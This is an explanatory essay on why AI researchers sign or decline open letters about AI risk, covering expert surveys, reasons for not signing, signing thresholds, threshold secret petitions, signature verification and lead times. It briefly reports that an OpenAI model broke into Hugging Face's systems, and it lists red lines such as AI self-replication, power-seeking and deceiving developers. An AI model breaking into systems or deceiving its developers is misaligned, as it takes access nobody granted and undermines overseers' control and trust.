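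*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found just as little agreement on priorities. Each expert could choose three of 24 areas of concern for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular area, and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power, which came second. If a statement names a single danger, most experts probably won't have it in their top three, which helps explain why so many of the pause letter's signatories had to sign for their own reasons.

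### Agreeing with a mild sentence

A survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a real counterpart to the invented example of the strong and vague texts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field asked AI experts how far they agreed with nine short sentences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses, again about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the study.

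Some 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But if the first statement had been an open letter, and everyone who agreed with it had signed, journalists would have counted that fifth among the worried.

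The average ratings show the same thing. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers rated the statement about concern 4.71, academics 3.95 and people in industry 3.71, so all three groups tended to agree with it. The averages for the statement that the risks are overstated were 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57, respectively. Only this second statement clearly separated safety researchers from the other two groups, and a letter based on it would have been far more divisive.

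Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The first group also tended to know less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with such ideas. If so, lists of signatories might largely reflect which scientists have read AI safety research.

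The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that the risks are overstated was only -0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings, including an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention extinction, and found no clear effect on their opinions. However, only 87 people reached that stage, and a short excerpt teaches little about the subject.

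### What lists show that surveys cannot

Signature lists are better than surveys at reaching people inside frontier AI companies. AI Impacts drew its survey sample from published papers, and these companies now publish less at the conferences it used, so the organisers think company staff are probably under-represented. More than 1,100 company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. They were self-selected, but no survey discussed here had nearly as many respondents known to work at such companies.

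Scientists who sign a public statement must also be willing to defend it to colleagues, employers and reporters, and they can't easily deny it later. A signature is therefore better evidence of commitment than an answer to an anonymous survey, although these same pressures will keep some worried scientists from signing.

On-the-record interviews show both who holds a view and how strongly, which neither a signature nor an anonymous average does. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. But Palisade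 found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, so their views can't be taken as representative of their companies.

Large surveys can be out of date by the time they appear, and AI Impacts' took 21 months. The news site Cybernews ran a quicker one, questioning 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That is higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, but opinion may not have changed, because the two surveys asked different questions and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

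The missing information about signatures would be fairly cheap to collect. A survey team could show a random sample of AI researchers the text of a statement, then ask how worried they are and whether they would sign it under their own names. The answers would give real values for the two signing rates, which are made up in the worked example. Struckman and Kupiec asked about some of the same topics, but they sent their questionnaires only to people who had already signed.

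## What keeps senior scientists from signing quickly

Nobody knows how many of the scientists who saw a given statement and didn't sign it disagreed with it. Some think the text is wrong, some agree with it but won't put their names to it, and some would sign if they had another week to think. Someone reading the list can't tell these groups apart, but an organiser has to treat them differently. Only those who already agree need to be mobilised. Those who think the text is wrong need an argument or a different text, which reminder emails don't provide.

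The fullest account of why people decline to sign statements they agree with comes from campaigners who in 2025 privately circulated a sentence in favour of banning superintelligence. They listed fourteen objections and answered each one. As advocates, they had a motive to make the objections look answerable. They didn't report how many people raised each objection, so their list can't show which one prevented the most signatures. They had also approached mostly safety researchers outside the frontier AI companies, who have fewer reasons to keep quiet than a company's chief scientist does.

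### Scientists who disagree

Yann LeCun has explained his refusals to sign, and they rest on disagreements that more time wouldn't have resolved. In spring 2023, while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, held an online discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". The discussion drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. LeCun favoured regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research. "Why slow down the progress of knowledge and science?" he asked, in a remark quoted by Fortune (2023). He also doubts that present methods lead anywhere near superintelligence. More recently, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said that people who expect large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to get there were "hypnotized".

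Ng wrote to his readers that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind about whether AI could cause human extinction, and that he was arranging to talk to people who thought it could.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who criticise exaggerated claims about AI, objected to the pause letter for a different reason. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they agree that misinformation, jobs and safety are among the main risks, but say the drafters chose a speculative version of each. For example, the drafters asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hard part is spreading propaganda, not writing it. They worry more about people trusting a chatbot's mistakes, and cite the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial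 articles it had drafted with an automated tool.

They also thought a pause was the wrong remedy because it would do nothing about products already on sale, and nobody could contain models small enough to run on a laptop. They expected the letter's alarming tone to help AI companies by making their products look powerful and giving them an excuse for secrecy. Narayanan objected to the extinction statement as well. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Other critics objected to such letters in general. The AI Now Institute published the complaint that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Someone who believes that would see signing such a letter as adding to the problem.

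Some people refuse because a statement asks for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, didn't sign the pause letter because he wanted governments to shut down frontier development. Demis Hassabis didn't sign it either. He thought a six-month halt would achieve nothing unless the whole world, including China, joined in, and he asked who would monitor it. He also feared that a very long halt could backfire, because computer chips would keep improving and far more people could then build dangerous systems. Neither man's absence meant that he thought AI was safe.

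A scientist who rejects one statement may sign a later one. Dean Ball attacked the superintelligence statement in October 2025 but signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, when he was working at OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. The second statement's wording clearly suited him better, but he had also changed jobs and seen nine more months of AI progress.

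### Objections to the wording

A scientist who agrees with a statement's main point may still object to an ambiguous word in it. The campaigners replied that any change would mean asking all the existing signatories again. That explains why an organiser won't change the word, but it doesn't give the scientist a reason to accept the wording.

A statement's wording is sometimes deliberately ambiguous. *Pacing the Frontier* says that society may need time to "address emerging risks". Nate Soares suspected that readers would think of AI models breaking into other companies' computers, while signatories would mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose and thought it was a good choice because it let more people sign. But a scientist who is careful about language could refuse to sign because of the ambiguity.

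Other people want the statement to mention their main concern. Hassabis thought for a long time before signing the 22-word sentence about extinction, because he would have liked another sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. The campaigners told people whose concerns were missing much the same thing, that a statement doesn't have to contain everything its signatories care about. Hassabis can accept this more easily than most scientists, because he can explain his caveats in almost any newspaper.

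Nearly everyone would also have worded the text differently. Soares signed the superintelligence statement even though he would have written a different one, to avoid what Mowshowitz calls "the narcissism of small differences". Mowshowitz signed it for the same reason but had declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed.

The campaigners told people who preferred their own wording to sign and then publish a fuller view elsewhere. *Pacing the Frontier* made this easier by printing comments alongside the names. According to The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI used his comment to say that he didn't know what form the tools for pacing AI should take, and that he hoped the governance around them wouldn't become excessive. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories (6%) left a comment, so the chance to do so can't have persuaded most of them to sign.

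The campaigners conceded that people who agree with the core of a statement but think it misrepresents their views have a good reason not to sign. They added only that such people might need to write a bestseller and appear on many podcasts to have the same effect alone. This argument for signing is strong for an unknown researcher but much weaker for someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who can make headlines by himself and whose signature organisers want most.

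Some objections that seem to be about wording are closer to real disagreement. For instance, several people might accept a ban on superintelligence only if the text explained how the ban would end. The campaigners answered that it would end as other bans do, once scientists agreed it was no longer needed and enough of the public supported lifting it. They conceded this could happen too late, and gave nuclear power as an example. That answer is unlikely to reassure a scientist who thinks excessive caution held back nuclear power for decades.

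### Doubts about expertise

Some of the people the campaigners approached felt that taking a position on policy needed more deliberation than giving an opinion on facts. Hinton, too, was readier to describe the danger than to recommend a policy in his interviews in early May 2023. He compared the danger to nuclear war, but told CNN "I don't have the solutions", and he wasn't sure what regulation would look like or whether it was possible, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023). Later that month he signed the extinction statement, which didn't require him to have a solution.

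The campaigners replied that policymakers need clear signals from experts before they take difficult decisions, and that staying silent also affects the outcome. They gave only thin evidence for the first claim, a remark by one policymaker. They also admitted that AI researchers aren't qualified to decide exactly when a pause should begin, and that expertise covers only a small part of what a statement could contain. A scientist could fairly conclude that a ban is outside their expertise too, since training neural networks doesn't teach anyone how to negotiate a treaty or find a hidden data centre. These scientists could more easily sign a claim about how well developers can predict what a new model will do, because they learn that from their own work.

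Other people told the campaigners that they didn't consider themselves experts. This is often a reasonable worry, even for well-known scientists. Many of the AI experts in Field's survey barely knew one of the basic ideas in AI safety research, and a celebrated computer vision specialist may never have studied AI safety. The campaigners suggested listing the positions each signatory has held and letting readers judge. That is honest, but it only helps readers who look past the number of names in the headline.

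### Saving influence for later

Senior scientists often know powerful people and may think that speaking to them privately will achieve more than signing a statement. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work with the US military. Geoffrey Hinton objected too, but he didn't sign. According to The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), he spoke to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin instead, and said afterwards that Brin was also a bit upset and that Google was not pursuing the work. The conversation may well have influenced Google, but its effect can't be separated from that of the employees' protest.

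Some of the people who declined to sign a call for a ban on superintelligence argued that people who worry about AI safety have limited political capital and shouldn't spend it on a statement. The campaigners answered that silence doesn't preserve influence, because other people go on talking and the public gets used to their version. For example, after the pause letter came out, LeCun said in a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Hinton nor Bengio believed there was a significant probability that AI would kill everyone. Aaronson could point out that Bengio had signed the letter, but he couldn't say the same of Hinton.

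Another group of campaigners goes further and accuses people who hide their beliefs of lying for personal gain. They say the usual excuse is the need to be tactical while playing "an inside game". The charge may be fair against someone who deliberately misleads the public, but it doesn't apply to a scientist who just doesn't sign a letter.

Speaking up can also damage a scientist's reputation, particularly if the warning seems alarmist. Extinction is no longer the taboo Krueger described, but the public may be tired of hearing about it. One reader of Mowshowitz's post on the superintelligence statement complained of twenty years of "never-ending" messages that the world was about to end, and predicted that nobody would listen until there was a real catastrophe. The campaigners answered that they had good arguments and eloquent signatories, which help in a debate but don't protect anyone from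 ridicule.

Scientists find signing much less frightening when others sign too. A signing threshold is the number of other signatories a person wants to see before signing. If thirty scientists agree with a text and each has a threshold of ten, none will sign first and the list will stay empty. The campaigners therefore suggested that nervous supporters promise to sign once enough others have. AI companies face a similar difficulty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among their leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

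### Waiting for a crisis

For a scientist who wants to save influence, the obvious time to use it is after a disaster. The campaigners partly agreed, citing the economist Milton Friedman's idea that most policy changes outside the normal range of debate happen when advocates exploit a crisis.

The events of July 2026 support the case for waiting. *Pacing the Frontier* was published about a week after news that an OpenAI model had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Axios attributed the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling advances. The attack also changed what some people were willing to say. Mowshowitz wrote that he would previously have called a forced slowdown premature, but now thought OpenAI might need to stop and fix its models. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July letter, had publicly written that "racing forward at all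 costs seems absurd" given the stakes (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

But it takes time to write a letter and collect names. On 13 October, about twelve weeks after the news of the attack on Hugging Face, a group of mainly academic scientists issued their own letter in response to such accidents. It's unclear when they started work on it. It's also unclear whether the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* began before the attack, though it would be remarkable if they drafted the text and recruited so many senior people in a week.

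The campaigners thought that scientists should sign before a crisis, because the public and politicians are more likely to react sensibly when something goes wrong if they already know what experts think. Scientists also don't have to guess the perfect moment, because a general sentence stays useful for years, as the 2023 one did.

Signing early can use up a scientist's credibility, as those who decline fear, because some statements look worse with time. Opponents of AI regulation were still mocking the pause letter years later. But scientists who wait have to decide which accident is bad enough to make them sign. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, yet someone who expected a catastrophe with many deaths could have treated it as a reason to keep waiting. And if the first unmistakable disaster is one that people can't recover from, scientists who waited for it will have no later chance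 to use their influence.

### Employers, contracts and public office

Scientists at companies may stay quiet even when nobody orders them to. In May 2023, after leaving Google, Hinton wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" (DW). In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, however, he said he had left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and had chosen the exact date so that he could speak freely at a conference. He said Google had encouraged him to stay and told him he could do whatever he liked on AI safety. But "you kind of censor yourself", he said, because it felt wrong to say things that would damage the company even if he could get away with it. Bengio had similarly said in 2023 that Hinton could have stayed and spoken out but was too loyal to do so. A law protecting employees who speak out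 would have made little difference to someone in Hinton's position.

Loyalty to Google doesn't fully explain why Hinton's name was missing from the pause letter. When he resigned, he said he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. But he still argued against the letter once he was free to support it. He told CNN that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't, and that it would be very hard to verify whether anyone had stopped, as BigDATAwire reported. In another interview he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" (Fortune (2023)). He did share much of the letter's concern, and thought companies shouldn't scale up their systems further until they knew whether they could control them (Fortune (2023)). But because he disagreed with the remedy, he probably wouldn't have signed while at Google even if the company had approved.

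Contracts can restrict scientists more directly. Confidentiality terms stop them from revealing what they know about unreleased systems, but usually leave them free to sign a general statement. Non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticising the company, are more of an obstacle. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to accept such terms, and those who refused, as Daniel Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. A former employee bound by such terms could sign the 2023 sentence, which names no company, far more safely than *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

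Some employers also expect staff to ask before they make public statements. Getting approval adds days, and a cautious manager can just not reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which should have reassured their staff, but 267 of the 1,134 people on its first-day list, or about 24%, were anonymous. Some may have feared their employers or wanted to avoid strangers online. A real name can also be missing for other reasons. The OpenAI employee known online as roon said that he had signed with his real name, and that the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler".

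Public office is less of a barrier to signing for politicians than for officials. Taking positions is part of a politician's job, and Don Beyer, a sitting member of the US Congress, signed the superintelligence statement. A scientist who works for a regulator might later have to judge the policy that a statement calls for, and having signed it could make that judgement look biased.

The chair of an official scientific report has a similar problem, since governments expect the chair to summarise evidence fairly. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which doesn't recommend particular policies, but in October 2025 he still signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. He was already famous for his views when he took the post. A less prominent chair might worry that a government would use their signature to dismiss the report.

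### Agreement that comes late

None of the campaigners' fourteen objections was a lack of time, probably because busy people tend not to answer at all and so give no objection to write down. Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed contributed nothing, even though they had already signed the letter. An organiser who gets no reply could easily mistake the silence for disagreement.

Some scientists need time because they are still changing their minds. In the 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton described "a eureka month or two" in which he became much more worried about AI. ChatGPT had just come out, he had seen a Google system explain why a joke was funny, and he had realised how much better digital systems are than brains at sharing what they learn. According to The Irish Times, an academic colleague then convinced him to speak out. He signed the extinction statement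 about two months after the pause letter appeared. The statement's milder text was an important reason, but if an organiser had approached him a few months earlier, he might still have thought the danger was a long way off.

More time doesn't always produce more signatures. One reader of an open letter about AI described on a discussion forum being uneasy about parts of it, including its trust in governments. The reader decided to sleep on it in case it seemed less bad later, but still disagreed with it after looking at it again.

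## How organisers collect signatures and how long it takes

An organiser usually shows the finished text privately to a few well-known people first. Once some of them have agreed to sign, the organiser sends it to a wider group with their names attached, checks that the people who reply are real, and publishes the text with a first list of signatories. After that, anyone can normally sign on a website.

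The Future of Life Institute recruited signatories for its March 2023 pause letter by first writing personally to leading researchers and people in the industry. Struckman and Kupiec report that hundreds of them had signed weeks before the letter came out, and think these expert names gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. The total passed 50,000 in under two months, so nearly all the signatories must have signed without a personal invitation.

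It's hard to say when the private approaches began. The letter is dated 22 March, only eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model the drafters chose as their limit. Anyone who signed weeks before 22 March either saw an earlier version of the letter or signed a text about a model that wasn't out yet. But most newspapers didn't report the letter until about a week after its official date, and the two students may have been counting back from then.

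Organisers who start by collecting signatures privately can still change the wording late and keep refusals hidden. A public list with only six names can look like a failure, even an hour after the organiser posts it.

### Recruiting for the Russell–Einstein Manifesto

Organisers of AI statements rarely publish their correspondence, but much of the correspondence behind the Russell–Einstein Manifesto survives. Eleven scholars signed this warning about nuclear war in July 1955. It began with a BBC radio talk by the philosopher Bertrand Russell on 23 December 1954. The German physicist Max Born was among those who wrote to him afterwards. In a letter of 21 January 1955, Born proposed a joint statement by Nobel laureates and suggested eighteen names (Nickerson, 2013, *Taking a Stand*). He hadn't worked out what the laureates should agree on, but he thought Russell's talk was only a general warning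 and that physicists ought to make "more positive suggestions".

Russell then asked Albert Einstein for advice. Einstein was very ill and told Russell to write the statement himself. On 5 April, Russell sent him the text and a list of fifteen other people who might sign. Einstein agreed to both in a letter dated 11 April, and died a week later. Russell heard the news on a flight to Paris and thought his plan had failed, but the letter was waiting at his hotel. McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement* explains that Russell had wanted Einstein's approval because other scientists would be more willing to sign a statement that the most famous of them had endorsed.

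Russell probably saved time by approaching several people at once. According to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 55769* (1996), he sent the text and the list to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr on about 5 April, the day he wrote to Einstein, so Bohr was probably looking at a list of people who had not yet agreed to anything. The date is the archivists' estimate, but it fits a letter of 20 April in the Russell Archives, in which Bohr wrote to Born about signing only two days after Russell learned of Einstein's reply. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who also signed, remembered the order a little differently, writing in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that Russell began to look for other signatures only after Einstein's reply.

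Only five of the fifteen scientists on Russell's April list signed: Born, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa. Bohr, Wolfgang Pauli and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha were among those who didn't. Russell also got signatures from four scientists who weren't on the list, including the geneticist Hermann Muller, whom he wrote to in early May. In late June, eleven weeks after first approaching the American chemist Harold Urey, Russell sent him a revised list, but Urey still didn't sign.

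Russell cared more about political balance than about Nobel prizes, but he had trouble getting it. His list included a Soviet physicist, Dmitri Skobeltzyn, and a Chinese scientist, and neither signed. Infeld, from Poland, was the only signatory from a communist country. Skobeltzyn was evidently still willing to work with the signatories, because he came to the first Pugwash conference, the meeting of scientists that the manifesto led to in 1957, and joined the committee that organised the later ones.

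Joliot-Curie, whose signature mattered to the political balance because he was a communist, nearly withdrew. According to Russell's autobiography, quoted on the Japanese page *最悪の事態の回避*, a colleague authorised to sign for Joliot-Curie arrived from Paris at 11.30 on the night before the press conference. Russell couldn't change the text because Einstein had died after signing it and it was too late to consult the others. Some time after midnight, they agreed to put Joliot-Curie's objections in footnotes, as Russell had already done for one of the Americans.

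Even with so few signatories, Russell mistakenly left Born's name off the manifesto when it was first published. Born had suggested the idea and had agreed in April to sign it. According to the Russell Archives, Russell later had to apologise in a press statement for having said that Born had refused.

### Signing thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a small difference between two groups can produce very different outcomes. His main example was a riot, in which each person joins once enough others have, but the model also applies to people who will sign a statement only after enough others have signed.

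Suppose ten scientists all agree with a statement, but each will sign only after a certain number of others have. The first scientist's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, and so on up to 9. The first signs, which is enough for the second, whose signature is enough for the third, and so on until all ten have signed. If the second scientist's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the list would stop at one name because everyone else would be waiting for at least two.

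Let N(k) be the number of people whose threshold is k or lower. When the list has k names, more people will sign if N(k) is greater than k, and signing stops when the two are equal. In the first group, N(k) is one more than k until everyone has signed. In the second group, N(1) is 1, so signing stops after the first name.

All ten still support the statement, and the organiser can rescue the list by finding one more person who will sign unconditionally. The list then has two names, so the two scientists with thresholds of 2 sign. That makes four, and everyone else then signs. Organisers therefore have good reason to spend weeks privately approaching a few people before publishing anything.

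Scientists also care who else has signed. Granovetter's model allows for this by letting a friend's decision count for more than a stranger's, and for many physicists in 1955 Einstein's name probably counted for more than a dozen others. The model also leaves things out, for example that people may change their minds after reading the news. Nobody has measured the thresholds of AI scientists, so the model can explain how a list might stall but can't show that any particular list stalled this way.

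### Conditional signatures and secret petitions

The second group of ten could all have signed if the organiser had asked for conditional signatures, which are promises to sign that take effect only if enough others, or certain named people, also sign. None of the ten scientists needs more than nine others, so if they all promise, the organiser can see that every condition is met. The signatures then take effect together, without anyone having to sign first.

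An organiser who collects conditional promises to sign looks for the largest group in which every member's condition is met. Public signing starts from an empty list and stops when the names already on it don't meet anyone else's condition. Conditions can also name particular people. If two famous scientists would each sign only if the other did, they could wait for each other for years, but an organiser who holds both promises can publish both names.

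For a few dozen scientists who trust the organiser, a private spreadsheet is enough. But a spreadsheet can leak, and a dishonest organiser could publish the names too early. *SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) describes a system for people who can't take that risk. In its example, a company's employees want to complain to the board about a vindictive chief executive, who could fire the first few to sign but not a hundred. They need a petition that hides every name until the hundredth person signs. Breuer calls this a threshold secret petition.

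The text is public, but the signers' names are encrypted. The key that would decrypt them is the sum of 100 secret numbers, s = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀, and each new signature releases one of these numbers. Someone who has 99 of them still can't work out the key, as long as a standard problem in cryptography remains too hard for computers to solve. Once the hundredth is released, anyone can add them up and read all the names.

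No single person should hold the unreleased numbers, so several key-holders each keep a share of every number and can recover it only if a set minimum of them cooperate. Separate validators check each person's identity without learning which petition that person wants to sign. The petition can have an expiry date, when the key-holders delete whatever they haven't released.

Breuer lists six requirements for such a petition:

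- Nobody can read the names before the threshold.
- Everybody can read them afterwards.
- Only eligible people with verified identities can sign.
- Nobody can sign twice.
- Nobody can withdraw a signature.
- Nobody can force a person to prove whether they have signed.

Breuer's own design doesn't fully meet the last requirement. An employee whose boss demands proof can go through the signing process in front of the boss, and if a new entry appears, it shows that the employee hadn't signed before. Breuer suggests a random delay before each entry appears, which makes the proof less convincing.

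A corrupt author could also create a petition as a trap and secretly keep the key, or enough dishonest key-holders acting together could read the names early. Fake signatures are particularly dangerous because they count towards the threshold. If an employer added 90 invented people to ten real ones, the petition would open and expose the ten. Breuer therefore thinks a permanent petition organisation that people have learned to trust would help.

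He also describes a version in which each person chooses their own threshold. The threshold includes the signer, so someone who wants 99 others to sign would choose 100. This version would publish the names of all ten scientists whose public list stopped at one name.

For a statement by AI scientists, though, the design has some drawbacks. Outsiders can't see the names before the threshold is reached, but they can count the encrypted entries, so a petition stuck at eight signatures would still suggest that few people agree. Signers can't set a condition such as "only if Hinton signs". A scientist who changes their mind because of new evidence can't withdraw. Breuer presents the design as a proof of concept and doesn't report that anyone has used it.

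### Checking who has signed

Open web forms attract pranksters. When the pause letter became news, its list briefly included the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, who publicly denied having signed and said he disagreed with the premise. The Future of Life Institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones while its staff caught up on checking them. The false LeCun signature was more harmful than Xi's, which nobody would believe, because readers could easily have thought LeCun had changed his mind.

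Organisers can let researchers sign using accounts they already have. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page lets signatories log in with their ORCID, a free identification number that many scientists attach to their publications, or request an email with a link that works once and expires after 20 minutes. A badge beside the signature shows whether the email address belongs to a university. The organisers delete the full address after a short period of moderation.

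Anyone can open an ORCID account, so an ORCID number is convincing mainly when years of publications are attached to it. A university email address proves a connection to the university, but first-year students have one as well as professors. When a senior scientist's name will be at the top of the list, it is worth confirming the signature by phone or personal email.

Organisers of staff letters can send the signing link to a person's work email address, which is better proof of current employment than details entered in a form. But the employer may be able to see that the message arrived. Anonymous signatories who worry about this need to prove their employment another way, such as by showing a staff badge on a video call or having a trusted colleague vouch for them. These checks take longer, and the organiser then knows the signatory's identity and has to protect it.

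Very large lists need a checking method that takes organisers less work per name. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence use its website to ask signatories to check each other, using the details and social media accounts each has provided. The number of checkers therefore grows with the number of signatures. Software removes obvious fakes, and another program combines signatories' judgements about who is notable to choose which names appear at the top. A group of fake accounts could vouch for one another, though the software estimates how far to trust each judgement. The method also can't check anonymous signatories, because that would reveal their identities to other signatories.

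Organisers who accept verified anonymous signatures check each person's employer or identity but don't publish the name. These signatures can show that a view exists inside a company whose staff are afraid to express it openly. But readers have to trust the organisers' checks, and they can't look up what the signatories have worked on. If fifty employees of an AI company sign anonymously, readers can't tell whether they are senior researchers or marketing staff. Organisers can publish job titles, but a title like "head of interpretability" identifies the person who holds it.

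Anonymity weakens a senior scientist's signature the most, because its value comes from the name. If Geoffrey Hinton had signed the Statement on AI Risk as "a retired researcher, Canada", hardly anyone would have noticed. A junior engineer's signature loses much less, since most readers wouldn't recognise the name anyway. Some people will sign only once enough others have, and anonymous signatures can help an organiser reach that number, at least when those people aren't waiting for particular colleagues to sign.

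How many people sign anonymously may depend on what a statement demands. In Janne Berg's study of 220 online petitions in Finland, as summarised by the Living Library, the type of demand was a key predictor of the share of anonymous signatures. Those petitions came from the general public, so the result may not apply to AI researchers. The study also didn't measure how much less seriously politicians or executives take anonymous signatures, which is still guesswork.

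### Agreeing on a text in person

Organisers can also bring the signatories together to write the statement, instead of sending a text around. This takes longer to organise, but people in the same room can settle a disagreement about a word in minutes. They can also agree on more detail than a text sent to strangers could include.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety collect signatures at meetings where a few dozen senior scientists and governance experts talk for several days and then sign a joint statement. The series began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks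 and deceiving its developers.

The organisers choose the guests, so agreement among them doesn't show that other scientists would agree. People who have flown to Venice for a meeting about AI risk also have a strong incentive to agree on a statement. The published texts don't show who turned down an invitation or which stronger sentences the participants dropped.

Similar meetings took place during the Cold War. Rotblat recalled that the 22 scientists who met at Pugwash, in Canada, in 1957 thought the meeting would probably end in disagreement. They agreed on most of the agenda, which he attributed partly to their trust in each other's scientific work. In September 1958, after a later conference, the group issued its Vienna Declaration and then circulated it to scientists in many countries, thousands of whom endorsed it. Negotiating the text in person in a small group before circulating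 it allowed the organisers to produce a detailed statement and still collect many signatures.

In summer 1955 Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had discovered nuclear fission, launched his own warning about nuclear weapons, the Mainau Declaration, at the annual gathering of Nobel laureates at Lindau, so he didn't have to arrange a meeting. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and 15 others signed, according to the Max Planck Society's *Quote from the Mainau Declaration of 1955*, so Hahn launched with more names than Russell had. But he and Born had been working on the plan since at least March. They had limited it to scholars from non-communist Western countries, which avoided the negotiations that kept Russell up past midnight.

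Joint papers usually take even longer, partly because a journal may ask for changes. In October 2023, about a week before the first international AI safety summit, in Britain, two dozen researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, published a first version of a paper on managing AI risks. The final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in the journal *Science* in May 2024, just before the second summit, in Seoul. In its press release, the University of Oxford warned that world leaders still needed to wake up to AI risks. Publishing early let the researchers reach the first summit without waiting for the journal, and the delay turned out to be useful because the final version came out in time for the second.

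### Lead times

The time from first draft to publication is unknown for most AI statements, because organisers seldom say when they started. The event that triggered a statement is easier to date, but the organiser may have begun work before it happened.

| Statement | First draft or triggering event | Published | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto | Text sent to Einstein, 5 April 1955 | 9 July 1955 | 95 days |
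| Mainau Declaration | Plan under way by 23 March 1955 | July 1955 | At least 14 weeks |
| Pause letter | First draft unknown; release of GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 22 March 2023 (date on the letter) | Unknown; private approaches began "weeks" earlier |
| Statement on AI Risk | Unknown | 30 May 2023 | Unknown |
| *Science* paper on extreme AI risks | First public version, October 2023 | May 2024 | About 7 months, plus an unknown time for the first version |
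| OpenAI staff letter | Board dismisses Sam Altman, 17 November 2023 | 20 November 2023 | 3 days |
| *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Venice | Meeting opens, 5 September 2024 | 16 September 2024 | 11 days, plus unknown preparation |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Unknown | October 2025 | Unknown |
| We Will Not Be Divided | Dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, February 2026 | February 2026 | Probably days; exact start unknown |
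| *Pacing the Frontier* | First draft unknown; news of the attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | About a week after the news |
| *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* | First draft unknown; the same news | 13 October 2026 | About 12 weeks after the news |

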